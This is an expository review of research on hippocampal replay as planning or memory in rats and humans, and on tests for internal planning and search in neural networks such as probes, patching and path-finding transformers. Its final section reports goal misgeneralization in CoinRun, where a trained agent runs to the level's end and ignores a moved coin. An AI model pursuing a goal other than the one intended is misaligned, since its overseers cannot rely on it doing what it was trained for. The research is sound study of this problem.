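Suppose a rat is about to leave the entrance of a maze, and the discount factor is 0.9. Square A lies two steps ahead on its usual route. The rat's stored values for left and right at A are both 0, so it picks each half the time. It then replays a remembered step in which left led to food worth 8. The replay raises the stored value of left, so the rat will always go left at A and get 8. Under its old policy it would have got 4 on average, so the gain is 4. Because A is two steps away, the need is 0.9<sup>2</sup> = 0.81.

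Square B has food worth 20 on one side, and again the rat has no preference there, so the gain is 10. But the rat reaches B on only one run in ten, and B is five steps away, so the need is 0.1 × 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.06. Square C is one step ahead, and the rat already makes the right choice there.

| Square | Gain | Need | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, on the usual route, with a choice to improve | 4 | 0.81 | 3.24 |
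| B, rarely visited, with a larger reward | 10 | 0.06 | 0.59 |
| C, just ahead, with the right choice already stored | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |

The rat should replay A first. If someone carried the rat to B, the need for B would rise to 1 and B's priority to 10, so the rat should replay B first.

This rule can produce replay in both directions. Before a rat sets out, need is highest just ahead of it, which favours forward replay. After it finds an unexpected reward, gain is highest at the last square before the reward. Once the rat has updated that square, gain rises at the square before it, and so on back along the path, which favours reverse replay. Mattar and Daw use this one rule to explain planning, learning and the strengthening of memories.

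Zhou, Kahana and Schapiro (2026), in *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation*, object that an animal cannot plausibly know how useful a replayed step will be before replaying it. Mattar and Daw largely concede this, since they present their theory as an account of which memories would be best to access in principle, not of how a brain finds them. Zhou and colleagues' more serious objection is that the theory predicts that replay always favours updates relevant to the present goal, which is hard to reconcile with rats that replay the arm they don't want.

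Replay of rewarding places is also not enough to support the theory. A place where a rat always finds the expected food is rewarding, but gain is low because the rat has nothing left to learn there. *Post-learning replay of hippocampal-striatal activity is biased by reward-prediction signals* notes that the studies behind the common view that reward biases replay generally did not separate reward from reward prediction error. Its own recordings also have several possible explanations, including that the brain replays the paths the rat is most likely to take next or those it has taken most often.

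### A maze with eight arms

In most earlier tasks, rats ran back and forth between a few fixed reward sites, so a replayed path to one of these sites could be a memory of the last visit or a plan for the next. Gillespie and colleagues designed a task in which the rat's previous and next destinations often differ.

Each trial started at a home port, where the rat got a little food. One of two central ports then lit up at random, and the rat had to hold its nose in it for 2 to 20 seconds to get a little more. It could then enter one of eight arms, only one of which, the goal, gave a large reward. After the rat had earned between 4 and 15 rewards at the goal, the goal moved to another arm without a signal, and the rat had to search again.

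In each of the four rats, between 35% and 47% of ripples came with replay of a part of the maze away from the rat. Before the choice, this replay did not change the chance that the rat would enter the replayed arm. It was more common for arms that had been goals earlier, even after they had stopped giving food, and for arms the rat had not visited for a while. About 95% of all ripples contained a continuous representation of some part of the maze, so the result doesn't depend on a small selection of events. A simpler decoder gave the same main results.

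This is strong evidence that replay did not decide which arm these rats entered, but the task may not have required much planning. The rats knew the maze very well, and once they had found the goal, they only had to remember which arm it was in. Unlike rats in mazes with moving barriers, they did not have to work out a route. Much of the replay before the choice also happened while they were eating the small rewards at the home and central ports. The time before a choice was therefore also the time after a reward, when other studies most often find replay of the past.

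Replay may not be completely independent of the next choice either. When Gillespie's team later trained more rats on almost the same task, the arm a rat was about to choose appeared in replay slightly more often than otherwise expected. Past goals again had a consistent influence. The small excess could mean that replay weakly guides the choice, or that the rat has already decided and its decision affects what it replays.

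Replay can be rare at the place where an animal has to choose. *Enhanced Reactivation of Remapping Place Cells during Aversive Learning* describes four rats that learned to avoid arms where they got shocks. Nearly all their replay occurred at the reward site between trials, and it showed no bias toward the safe or the shock arms. Only two rats had any replay just before the choice arms. One replayed a shock arm twice and then took the safe one. On trials where the experimenters had left it no choice, the other twice replayed a shock arm followed by a safe arm, as if comparing the two.

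### Replay at different moments

Replay could still guide choices at some moments and store memories at others. Ólafsdóttir, Carpenter and Barry (2017), in *Task Demands Predict a Dynamic Switch*, recorded eight rats on a six-metre Z-shaped track. The rats stopped for food at each corner and then had to turn the right way to get the next reward. The researchers called the first and last five seconds of each stop "engaged" and the time in between "disengaged".

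The engaged periods contained 1,415 bursts of place-cell activity, and the disengaged periods contained 3,010. In the engaged periods, 62% of the bursts represented travel in the rat's current direction, and 81% represented one of the two arms that met at the corner. In the disengaged periods, the figures were 52% and 71%, and neither differed from chance.

Before correct turns, the engaged bursts favoured the nearby arms and the rat's current direction, but before wrong turns they showed no significant bias toward either. A classifier predicted whether the rat would turn correctly with 62.8% accuracy, compared with 49.6% for shuffled data. It used three features of a burst: whether it was local, whether it matched the rat's direction and how strong the ripple was. Bursts from the disengaged periods did not predict the turn reliably.

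The evidence about mistakes is fairly limited, with only 90 engaged bursts before wrong turns. The researchers could not show that the difference between correct and wrong turns was larger in engaged than in disengaged periods (p = 0.14 for local activity and 0.19 for direction). A lapse of attention could also make a rat's replay less focused and cause the rat to turn the wrong way, without the replay affecting the turn. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues write that a causal link is "still to be proven".

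In *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023) looked for both functions in people. Participants learned two separate "worlds", each with two paths of three pictures. Each path ended in a reward of 0 to 9 points that drifted over time. Each trial started with one of two pairs of shapes, and both pairs led to the same two paths. As in the spaceship task, a planner can apply what it learns from one pair to the other, but a simple model-free learner cannot.

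The latest reward influenced people's choices about equally whether or not the pair of shapes had changed, so they evidently used their knowledge of the paths. The researchers measured the magnetic fields from brain activity and trained a classifier to recognise each picture from them. Before a choice, the classifier tended to detect the pictures of a path in order, about 70 milliseconds apart. This replay was stronger when the pair had changed and planning was more useful, but only for the paths in the current world. After people saw their points, replay instead favoured paths they had recently visited less often.

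These results support both accounts, each at a different moment. They also fit the view in *The hippocampus as a generative model* (Nalluru, Glitz and colleagues, 2026) that the hippocampus generates sequences both to explore possible futures and to train the brain's own circuits. But Wimmer and colleagues combined the two paths of the current world to get a stronger signal, so their main result shows only that people replayed relevant paths more when planning was useful. It does not show that they replayed the better path more than the other, or that replay changed anyone's choice. A person could also have updated the values for both pairs of shapes immediately after the reward. The researchers gave people less reason to do this by switching between worlds at random, so that people could not predict which choice would come next.

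### Replay without values or plans

Zhou and colleagues show that ordinary memory retrieval can produce many of the patterns that researchers have interpreted as planning or value learning. In their model, an animal moving through a series of places maintains a "context", a fading mixture of its recent experiences. It links each place to the current context in both directions, with stronger links for places that are new or rewarding.

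In the model, when the animal rests, its surroundings bring one place to mind. That place recalls its context, the context recalls another place, and the new place changes the context. Neighbouring places have similar contexts, so the sequence tends to follow a path that the animal has walked, forward or backward. Each place can appear only once per sequence. Places the animal has practised often are made less likely to start a replay, so that more replays start from less familiar ones.

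The model uses one set of parameters for all its simulations and never calculates the value of an action, yet it reproduces replay of rewarded places, replay of paths the animal has never taken, and a bias away from recent paths. Its stronger links for rewarding places and its suppression of practised ones would also favour the kinds of arms that dominated replay in Gillespie's rats. *A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure* selects experiences to replay by their strength, their similarity to the one just replayed, and whether the animal has already replayed them. It likewise does not calculate what would help the next decision.

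Zhou and colleagues aimed for a qualitative match to the data, so their success doesn't show that the brain works this way. But it is another reason not to treat replay as evidence that the brain is evaluating options just because the replay reaches a reward or joins familiar places into a new route.

Antonov and Dayan suggest a different reason for replaying neglected places. An animal might do so because those places could be worth exploring. They extend Mattar and Daw's theory to an animal that is unsure how its environment works. Suppose the animal knows that one option gives a reward with probability 0.51, and its best guess for another is 0.50, but with great uncertainty. If it ignores the uncertainty, it gains more from updating the first option. It gains more from updating the second if it takes into account that trying that option could reveal a much better reward, which it could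 then collect many times.

Replay of a rarely visited arm could therefore be part of how an animal decides whether to try it. That explanation doesn't easily fit Gillespie's rats, because they were no more likely to enter an arm after replaying it. It might better fit animals that are still learning a maze, but Antonov and Dayan's predictions for this case come from simulations and have not yet been tested in experiments.

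### Why interrupting replay does not settle the question

One way to test this is to interfere with replay and see whether the animal's choices change. In 2012 Jadhav and colleagues detected ripples in awake rats that were learning a W-shaped maze, and cut each ripple short with an electrical pulse. These rats did worse when they had to remember which outer arm they had last visited and choose the other one. Control rats that received the same pulses slightly later, after the ripples, did not have this difficulty. The rats with interrupted ripples still learned the simpler rule of returning from an outer arm to the centre about as well as other rats.

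The experiment shows that awake ripples matter for this task, but not what they contribute. Suppose a rat at the centre replays the left arm six times and the right arm four times before it goes left. Stopping all ten replays would prevent them from helping the rat compare the arms, keep its last visit in memory, or add to its long-term memory. If replay serves any of these functions, the rat should do worse.

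The planning, storage and value accounts make different predictions about what happens if researchers interrupt only a rat's replays of the left arm of a maze before it chooses an arm. On the planning account, the rat's odds of choosing left or right should change on that trial. On the storage account, that choice should stay the same, but the rat may remember the left arm less well the next day. On the value account, the effect should depend on whether the left arm's value still needed updating. Researchers would have to decode each replay within tens of milliseconds to interrupt it in time. They would also need a control in which they interrupted replays of the right arm equally often.

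Interventions can have side effects too. In *Disrupting neural activity related to awake-state sharp wave-ripple complexes prevents hippocampal learning*, Nokia, Mikkonen and colleagues (2012) trained rabbits to associate a signal with a stimulus that makes them blink, and shone a bright light at them between trials. Rabbits that saw the light just after ripples learned especially badly. The light left the ripples intact but set off a slower theta-band rhythm in the hippocampus. An electrical pulse that ends a ripple may similarly affect what the brain does next. It would also miss the replay that occurs without ripples.

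The effect also seems to depend on the task. *Disruption of awake sharp-wave ripples does not affect memorization of locations* (Deceuninck and Kloosterman, 2024) found no such impairment when rats repeatedly had to learn new locations.

Gillespie, Astudillo Maya and colleagues (2024), in *Neurofeedback training can modulate task-relevant memory replay rate in rats*, instead increased the number of ripples. They used the eight-arm task again, but at one of the two central ports the rat now had to keep its nose in place until its hippocampus produced a large enough ripple, which triggered a tone and food. At the other port, it only had to wait for about the same time. The researchers raised the required ripple size over several weeks.

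The four trained rats learned to produce ripples about twice as often at the first port as at the second while they waited for the food. Replay of distant parts of the maze also became more frequent and represented the same kinds of places as before. But the rats' choices did not improve. They were about as efficient at finding new goals, and about as reliable at returning to known ones, after the first port as after the second.

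This is some evidence that more replay doesn't lead to a better choice on the same trial. But the rats partly cancelled the manipulation by leaving the central ports sooner after the food than untrained rats did. By the time they chose an arm, their total number of ripples was about the same as in untrained rats. The comparison between the two ports is a better test, because the first port still led to slightly more replay of distant places overall.

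The manipulation also had no consistent effect on which arm the rats replayed. If a rat replays every option twice as often, the balance between them stays the same, and its choice might too. Jadhav's team reduced replay and found worse choices, while Gillespie's team increased it and found no change. These results are compatible, because a rat may need some replay without benefiting from more. Neither team changed the replay of one path while leaving the others alone.

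### Networks whose replay can be edited

Researchers can make this kind of change precisely in an artificial network. *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* (Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar, 2024) describes a recurrent network of 100 units trained to find a hidden reward in small mazes and return to it repeatedly from random starting places. The network had 20 seconds in each maze, and each maze had its own arrangement of walls. The researchers froze the network's weights after training.

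At each point the network could either move, which took 400 milliseconds of simulated time, or generate a hypothetical path of up to eight moves, called a rollout, which took 120 milliseconds. To generate a rollout, it sampled moves from its own policy and predicted where each would lead. It then received those moves as input, together with a prediction of whether they had reached the goal. The ability to generate rollouts was built in, but the network had to learn when to use them and how to respond to the results. After training, it used rollouts for about 30% of its steps.

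The researchers then tested whether the content of the rollouts mattered. Just after the network first found the reward, they made it perform a fixed number of rollouts and counted the moves it needed to return. It needed fewer moves as the number of rollouts increased, up to at least 15. When they blocked the rollout results from reaching the network but let it run for as many steps, the benefit was much smaller. Most of the improvement therefore came from the content of the rollouts, not the extra computing time.

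In a second test, which bears directly on evaluation, the researchers had the network perform a single rollout from the same history each time. The network became more likely to make the first move it had imagined if the rollout reached the goal, and less likely if it did not. This result also makes the planning account more precise. If a replayed path can lead an animal either toward a place or away from it, almost any choice can seem to fit the account unless the experimenter knows in advance whether the path was a good one.

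Jensen's network therefore generates candidates, checks them against a goal and acts on the result. The network could hardly have imagined paths without the machinery its designers built in, so it doesn't show that networks develop search on their own. It is more useful as a known example of what the evidence should look like when imagined paths guide choices.

Jensen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in Widloski and Foster's recordings of rats among movable barriers. When a replayed path reached the Home well without crossing a barrier, its first step matched the rat's next move more often than when the replayed path did not. There was no such difference when the rat was about to look for food in an unpredictable place, because it could not know which paths were good. But a rat that already knows the way home will tend both to replay a good path and to walk it, even if the replay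 does not influence its choice.

To get around this, the researchers looked at series of at least three replays during a single pause. If each replay improves the rat's policy, later ones should reach the goal more often, and they did. The third replay clearly reached it more often than the first (p = 0.009), and the second probably did too (p = 0.068). Rats might also stop replaying once they have found a good path, which could produce some of this trend. The researchers could rule this out in the artificial network, though not in rats, by drawing two rollouts each time, feeding one back to the network and scoring only the other.

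Other networks produce replay with no goal at all. Casco-Rodriguez, Krishna and Baraniuk (2026), in *Second-Order Dynamics in Noisy RNNs Produce Exploration and Temporal Compression in Replay*, study recurrent networks trained only to keep track of a position from information about its velocity. The networks get no reward and have no choices to make. Because random noise constantly disturbs their activity, they have to learn to correct it. When the velocity input stops, noise and correction continue, and the activity changes by

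Δr = σ<sup>2</sup>Δt ∇log p(r) + ση

Here r is the network's activity, and p(r) describes how common each pattern of activity was while the network tracked positions. The first term moves the activity toward more common patterns, and the second is random noise of size σ over a time step Δt. The activity therefore wanders through the kinds of paths that the network followed during training, and decoding it will yield trajectories.

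Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues then added two features. Negative feedback, which suppresses units that have recently been active, pushed the network out of familiar patterns and made it explore more widely, but also slowed the replay. Momentum, which keeps the activity moving in its current direction, made the replay faster. With both, the network produced varied paths faster. Speed and variety are also properties of hippocampal replay, and they can look purposeful. Rats may still use replay to choose, but the existence, speed and variety of the paths are not evidence that they do.

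### Testing a path found in a network

Suppose an investigator decodes a path to the cheese from a maze network's activations just before the network moves. The path could be a memory of an earlier run, as many replays in Gillespie's rats seem to have been. To check, the investigator needs trials on which the last route, the most frequently used route and the current best route each start with a different turn. A decoded path that keeps following an old route after the cheese has moved is probably a memory, while one that follows the new best route before the network has ever taken it contains information about the future.

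A network may use a represented future path for learning rather than for its next choice. Even with frozen weights, a recurrent network could use the path to update activations that affect its moves much later. An investigator can distinguish the two uses by altering the path at one moment and recording both the next move and the moves on later trials in the same maze. If only the later moves change, the network is using the path to update stored information, but if the next move changes too, the path is guiding the choice. Language models need a similar test because the look-ahead a model writes out may not determine its move.

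The alteration should replace one path with another rather than delete activity. A network that loses a whole group of activations may play worse for many reasons, such as having less time or capacity to compute, and stopping ripples has the same problem. The investigator could swap a path that reaches the cheese for one of equal length that runs into a wall, and leave everything else the same. If the network compares paths, it should become less likely to take the first step of the blocked path and more likely to take the first step of a good alternative. If it carries out whatever path is active, it will walk into the wall.

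## What decoding, intervention and weight analysis show in artificial networks

To swap one path for another inside a network, investigators must first find where the network represents the paths. They usually begin with decoding, for example by training a probe to read whether the route will pass through a certain square. Decoding can support the first part of the claim, that the network represents the future. It can also support the second part, that the network considers alternatives, if the probe detects routes the network later rejects.

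The next step is to remove or replace those activations and record how the output changes. Only an intervention can show that the result of an evaluation drives the action. It can also test the evaluation itself, for example by swapping a good path for a blocked one. The last step is to read from the weights how the network makes the comparison. This helps most in testing whether the choice adapts, because the network will use the same weights for goals and mazes that nobody has tested.

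Most of this work uses transformers, the type of network behind language models. A transformer receives a sequence of tokens, which are words or other symbols, and each layer computes activations at every position. Components called attention heads copy information between positions. In a language model, they copy only from earlier positions to later ones.

### What a probe has to beat

If a probe can predict a maze network's next five moves with 80% accuracy from the network's activations and 75% from the raw map, the network has added little. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison with a network that finds paths in trees. The network receives each tree as a list of edges, with one token for the upper end of each edge and one for the lower end. A probe trained to read the whole edge from the activations at its second token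 had an F1 score (which combines missed and false detections, with 1 as perfect) of 0.11 before the first layer and 1.00 after it, so the first layer must have combined information about the two ends.

A network with random weights also mixes its inputs, and a probe can sometimes decode information from the mixture that it could not decode from the raw input. Investigators should therefore train the same probe on an untrained copy of the network. Only the probe's improvement in accuracy over that copy results from training the network.

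A large probe creates another problem, because it can work out the answer itself. Given activations that merely contain the map, a powerful enough probe could solve the maze. Investigators therefore often use linear probes, which only compute a weighted sum of the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure the problem. They gave each type of word a random label and trained the probe again, so that it could succeed only by memorising. They call the difference between the real and the random accuracy selectivity:

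selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

At similar accuracy, their linear probes were more selective than larger ones at identifying parts of speech.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that selectivity penalises a probe for being good at memorising, and that simple probes are more likely to miss what a network has learned. The objection is reasonable if we only want to know whether information is present. That is too weak a test for search, because the map of a new maze always contains the best route in principle. A small probe is better for testing whether the network has already worked out the route.

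Random labels are also an imperfect way to isolate the probe's contribution, because accuracy on them depends on the model's activations as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that this accuracy fell substantially when the researchers replaced the trained model with a random one.

As in replay research, the choice of what to shuffle determines which coincidence researchers can rule out. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that separate successful from failed states at different points in a language model's written reasoning. Success rates differ between positions, so a probe could do well by detecting only the position. To rule this out, the researchers shuffled labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes still did better than their shuffled-label controls, by an average of 0.284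 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In a maze experiment, the equivalent would be to shuffle routes only among mazes with the cheese in the same corner.

### Breadcrumbs and pre-caching

A probe can pass all these controls and still give a false impression of planning. Suppose a language model is writing a recipe, and a probe detects that the word "oven" will come four words later. The model may have identified the text as a baking recipe because that helps it predict the next word. The same information makes "oven" likely later, so the probe succeeds even though the model has not prepared for it. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) calls such traces breadcrumbs and contrasts them with pre-caching, where the model computes something that is useless for the next word because a later position will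 need it.

Training can produce pre-caching because later positions read the activations of earlier ones. An error at position 9 can therefore change what the network learns to compute at position 5. If L<sub>j</sub> is the error at position j and θ<sub>i</sub> stands for the weights as the network uses them at position i, training follows the gradient

Σ<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>j≥i</sub> ∂L<sub>j</sub>/∂θ<sub>i</sub>

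Wu and his co-authors removed the terms with j greater than i and called the result myopic training. A myopic network can still use breadcrumbs from earlier positions, but training does not reward it for preparing them.

They first tried this on a task that requires preparation. At each position the network received a random number x. It usually had to repeat that number, but with probability p it had to add up sin(10x) for the ten previous numbers. Computing ten sines at once is hard for a small network, so it does better to compute one at each position and store it. With p at 0.1, the error was 0.016 after ordinary training and 0.97 after myopic training, compared with 1.26 for always answering zero. Probes detected the sine of the current number after the first layer of the ordinarily trained network, even with p at 0.01, when the network never needs about 90% of the sines.

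The result was different on ordinary text. GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters, had a prediction error of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could not read other positions had an error of 5.33, so the myopic model still got about 94% of the benefit of context. Breadcrumbs therefore seem to explain most of what GPT-2 carries forward. Pre-caching mattered more in larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters, although at these sizes the researchers continued training existing models instead of starting from scratch. Current language models are much larger, so the GPT-2 result is a poor guide to them.

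In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) add a third explanation, which they call circuit sharing. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so if a feature is useful at one position, the network may also compute it where it has no use. They also found that pre-caching mattered more in tiny models trained on children's stories, where the error was 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training. Grammar probes did about equally well on both kinds of model, so pre-caching must have helped with something other than simple syntax.

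In March 2026 they reported a more direct test on Gemma 2 2B, a language model from Google. They removed one feature at a time and measured how much the model's predictions changed:

Q = total change in later predictions ÷ change in the next prediction

If removing a feature changes the next prediction by 0.02 and the later ones by 0.06 in total, Q is 3. A high Q suggests pre-caching. The researchers then trained a linear readout to predict tokens up to five places further ahead, and checked which features it relied on. At every distance tested, features with a high Q contributed less to the readout's predictions than features that mainly affected the next prediction.

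This makes it hard to infer preparation just because a later word is decodable, but it does not rule out planning in particular cases. The result is a correlation across a great many features, so a few planned words would hardly affect it. Q would also classify a planned word as serving the next token if the plan already shaped that token. Hanna and Ameisen require a plan to have this effect, and researchers look for it when a model prepares a rhyme. Pre-caching does not establish planning either, since the network that stored sines was not choosing between alternatives.

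Breadcrumbs also contain only part of the information a network could encode about later words. *LightMTP* (2026) reports that extra training to predict several tokens ahead makes later tokens easier to decode, but eventually makes next-token predictions worse. Those predictions would not get worse if the same features worked equally well for predicting the next token and later ones.

### Changing the activations

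Ablation and patching show whether a network uses what a probe has found, but they can also mislead. Suppose an investigator removes the activity that represents "the route goes through the north door", and the network starts to choose worse routes. Any disturbance of that size might have done the same, so the investigator should also remove random patterns of equal size, at the same layer and moment, and count only the effect beyond what those removals cause. The effect should also be specific, leaving routes that never went near the north door unchanged.

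If an ablation has no effect, a backup may have taken over. In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to find shortest paths. In the version with eight attention heads per layer, several heads learned to do the same job. Removing one of them would probably change little, even if the job is essential. Investigators can instead remove all the suspected duplicates together, or measure the effect just after the ablated component, before later layers can compensate.

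Patching can also create activations that the network never produces by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple geometrical example. Suppose a network's natural activations all lie within a circle of radius 1. If we take the first coordinate from the point (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), we get (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and outside the circle. This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers. But it can also activate pathways that are inactive on natural inputs, and these may produce the result the investigator hoped for.

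Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such silent pathways in four language models so they could tell when a patch had worked for the wrong reason. One popular method learns which part of the activations to patch by trying to produce the desired output. When the planted pathways visibly pushed single units outside their normal range, 81% to 100% of this method's successes on a task of choosing between "he" and "she" came mainly through those pathways. Measuring how unnatural the patched activations were did not expose the problem. Holding later units within their natural ranges and checking whether the effect survived worked better, but this often missed pathways in which every unit stayed within its range.

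The problem may be rare in practice. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful patches depended on units outside their normal range. But in unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did on a grammar task when Liu and Chen kept the method from using the part of the activations that normally carries the answer. A patch adjusted until it works therefore deserves more suspicion than one that copies complete activations from a natural run.

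Even a clean intervention may change only the action and not the plan behind it. Activations near the output often encode "turn left" directly, and strengthening them will make the network turn left in any maze. To change the plan, the investigator should edit a later step of the route, such as replacing the north door with the south door as the sixth step, and use the map to predict the first move. If the edit changes the plan, the network should turn left in mazes where the south door is to the left and right where it is to the right, and later go through that door. If the network makes the same turn in every maze, the edit has changed only the action.

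### Reading the weights

Interventions show what a network does on the inputs the investigator chose. A network that compares routes in a thousand mazes might use a simpler heuristic in the next one. The weights are the same for every input, so a rule read from them also applies to inputs nobody has tested.

Brinkmann and colleagues found a rule of this kind in the last two layers of their tree network. For every edge except those from the current node to its children, an attention head lowers the child's score and raises the parent's. These effects roughly cancel for most nodes that have both a parent and children. A leaf elsewhere in the tree has no children, so its score only falls. The score of a child of the current node isn't lowered, and it rises if that child has children of its own. The network therefore favours children that are not dead ends. We can predict that this rule will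 fail when both children have children of their own, because it then gives no good reason to prefer the one that leads to the goal.

Analyzing weights can also show that one network contains two methods. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) separates the weights of a small transformer into an algorithmic part and a heuristic part. A one-layer network can solve graphs in which no two connected points are more than three steps apart. When the training data included graphs with connected points four steps apart, the network learned the algorithm poorly and relied more on the heuristic. Both methods would give the same answer on many test graphs, so performance tests could easily miss the difference.

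Weight analysis is still practical mainly for small networks or small parts of large ones. In deeper networks, each layer changes what the next one receives, so investigators usually need activations from real inputs to tell which of the many possible interactions matter.

### Climbing a tree

Path finding is a good test of these methods because we know what a correct algorithm must do. Brinkmann and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer on 150,000 trees with 16 nodes each. Given a tree, its root and a goal leaf, the network had to output the path from root to goal. It succeeded on 99.7% of 15,000 trees that were not in its training data.

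The network works backward from the goal. It copies the goal to the position where it will write its next step, and each later layer replaces the node there with its parent, so five layers can climb five edges. For goals further away, it also climbs from other nodes, stores these partial paths at positions whose tokens it doesn't need, such as commas, and then joins the paths.

To test this account, the researchers used causal scrubbing, which swaps activations between inputs that should be equivalent if the account is correct. For example, the head in layer 4 should write the node three edges above the goal, so they replaced its output with its output on another tree that had the same node in that position. Performance stayed close to normal on paths of up to five steps. They then replaced the stored partial paths. Performance did not change on paths of up to four steps, dropped very little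 at five, and dropped a lot beyond that. This pattern is hard to explain as general damage, because the network got worse mainly on the longer paths, where it should need the partial paths if the account is correct.

The network represents later steps, uses them to choose, and adapts immediately to new trees and goals. It would pass the earlier sections' tests with new walls and cheese positions. Yet its backward climb is not a search, because every node in a tree has only one parent, so the network never has to choose between routes. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) describes the same asymmetry between climbing and descending in a network that writes out its steps. That network first follows the path from goal to root and then reverses it. The first network's rule for avoiding dead ends does compare children, but not by whether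 they lead to the goal.

### Merging what can be reached

Finding a path is harder in graphs where several edges can lead to the same point. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) describes six-layer transformers trained to name the next point on a path from a start to a goal in directed graphs without loops. A network trained on ordinary random graphs, where the goal is usually only one or two steps away, often failed at longer distances, while one trained with all distances equally common was nearly perfect.

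The researchers concluded that this network stores, for each point, the set of points reachable from it. Each layer can then merge these sets. For example, a graph might have one branch leading from the start S through A, B and C to the goal G, and another leading from S through D, E and F to a dead end H.

| Point | Reachable within 1 step | Within 2 steps | Within 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | A, D | A, B, D, E | A, B, C, D, E, F, G, H |
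| A | B | B, C | B, C, G |
| B | C | C, G | C, G |
| D | E | E, F | E, F, H |
| E | F | F, H | F, H |

From one column to the next, each point's set merges with the sets of all the points it can already reach. For example, A can reach B and C within two steps, and B can reach G, so A's next set includes G. After two merges, A's set contains the goal and D's does not, so the network should go to A. It never has to follow the lower branch to its end and then backtrack.

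The saving grows quickly. If a graph has ten forks in a row, and the two branches of each fork rejoin after two steps, there are 1,024 routes of 20 steps from start to end, but five merges are enough to cover them all. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, proved that a transformer with k layers (three or more) can look 1 + 2<sup>k−3</sup> steps ahead in a similar way, which is 9 steps for six layers and 129 for ten. Their proof covers all graphs of a given size, but it uses weights that they constructed themselves, so it doesn't show that any particular trained transformer searches this way.

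Choosing between A and D in this way is search over the next move, like scoring the available moves with a rebuilt successor representation. Most of the computation would be the same for any goal, but the network still checks whether A and D each lead to the current goal, and the result determines its choice. The network doesn't need to represent a complete route, and the check doesn't favor a short route over a long one if both reach the goal.

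The evidence that the trained network does this does not cover everything in the table. The researchers changed individual attention weights on 2,000 inputs, recorded which changes affected the answer, and reconstructed the flow of information. For almost all inputs, they found an unbroken chain of merges along the correct path, which they did not find in an untrained network. But this criterion did not require them to find the set for the losing branch, or to show that the branch lost because its set lacked the goal. The network could also merge backward, collecting the points from which G can be reached, and then D would never enter the set. A useful test would replace the activations for A and D, late in the network, with those from a graph where only D leads to G. A network that compares the two sets should then choose D.

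*Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) looked for traces of paths that a network did not take. The researchers used graphs with two correct paths and one decoy, none of which shared intermediate points. Before the network wrote its answer, its activations carried 7.6 times as much information about the unused correct path as about the decoy when paths were short, and 1.45 times when they were long. Merged sets would leave such a trace, because both correct paths connect the start to the goal. But the researchers did not intervene, so the network may not have used this information to choose.

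### Choosing by distance

A network can also find paths without working through a chain of steps. Cohen and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on graphs with up to ten points. After the first layer, edges that were close together in the graph had similar activations. The distances between activations had a correlation of 0.92 with those from a standard method for laying out a graph, the spectral decomposition of its Laplacian (a matrix that records which parts of the graph are connected). In the second layer, some attention heads attended to edges at the current point and others to edges at the target.

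The researchers turned this into an algorithm that repeatedly takes the available edge closest to any of the target's edges. The algorithm found the shortest path in 99.32% of test cases, compared with 99.42% for the network. A network that works this way compares possible moves against the goal, so in a limited sense it searches over the next move. It doesn't represent the steps between that move and the goal, so a probe for the later route would find little, even though the network uses the goal to choose each move.

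The matching scores are weak evidence that the network uses this algorithm, because any good shortest-path method would score about the same. For example, *MINAR* (2026) reports that another type of network, trained to predict shortest distances, repeatedly updates each point's distance from those of its neighbours, as in the classic Bellman-Ford algorithm. Cohen and colleagues correctly predicted that their network would fail if it had fewer activations per position than the graph had edges, but other algorithms might need that capacity too. Checking whether the network and the algorithm fail on the same graphs would be more informative. So would replacing an edge's activations with natural ones that lie closer to the target. If the network then takes that edge even though it leads away from the goal, it is choosing by distance.

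## Identifying the goal behind the behaviour

A network that favours one branch because it leads to the target must represent that target. In the studies of path-finding networks, the investigators knew the target because they specified it in the input. Many networks receive no such instruction, and finding a plan in one of them shows where the network is heading but not which feature of that destination it seeks. For example, if the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, a route to the cheese was also a route to the corner, so both goals predict the same moves there.

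### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a network to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They rewarded the network only for reaching the coin, which during training was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When they later moved the coin to random places, the character still dodged the obstacles but usually ignored the coin and ran to the end.

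Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization: a network keeps its skills in a new situation but appears to pursue a different goal from the one training rewarded. Hubinger and colleagues had described such a case in their red doors example, but they were concerned with networks that search. Langosco and colleagues point out that it can also happen without any internal optimization. In CoinRun, for example, a habit of running right and jumping over obstacles would be enough to produce it.

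A network can collect many coins without pursuing them, so the number it collects can be misleading. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a network trained in the same way got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The network therefore probably picked up most of its coins because they happened to be in its way.

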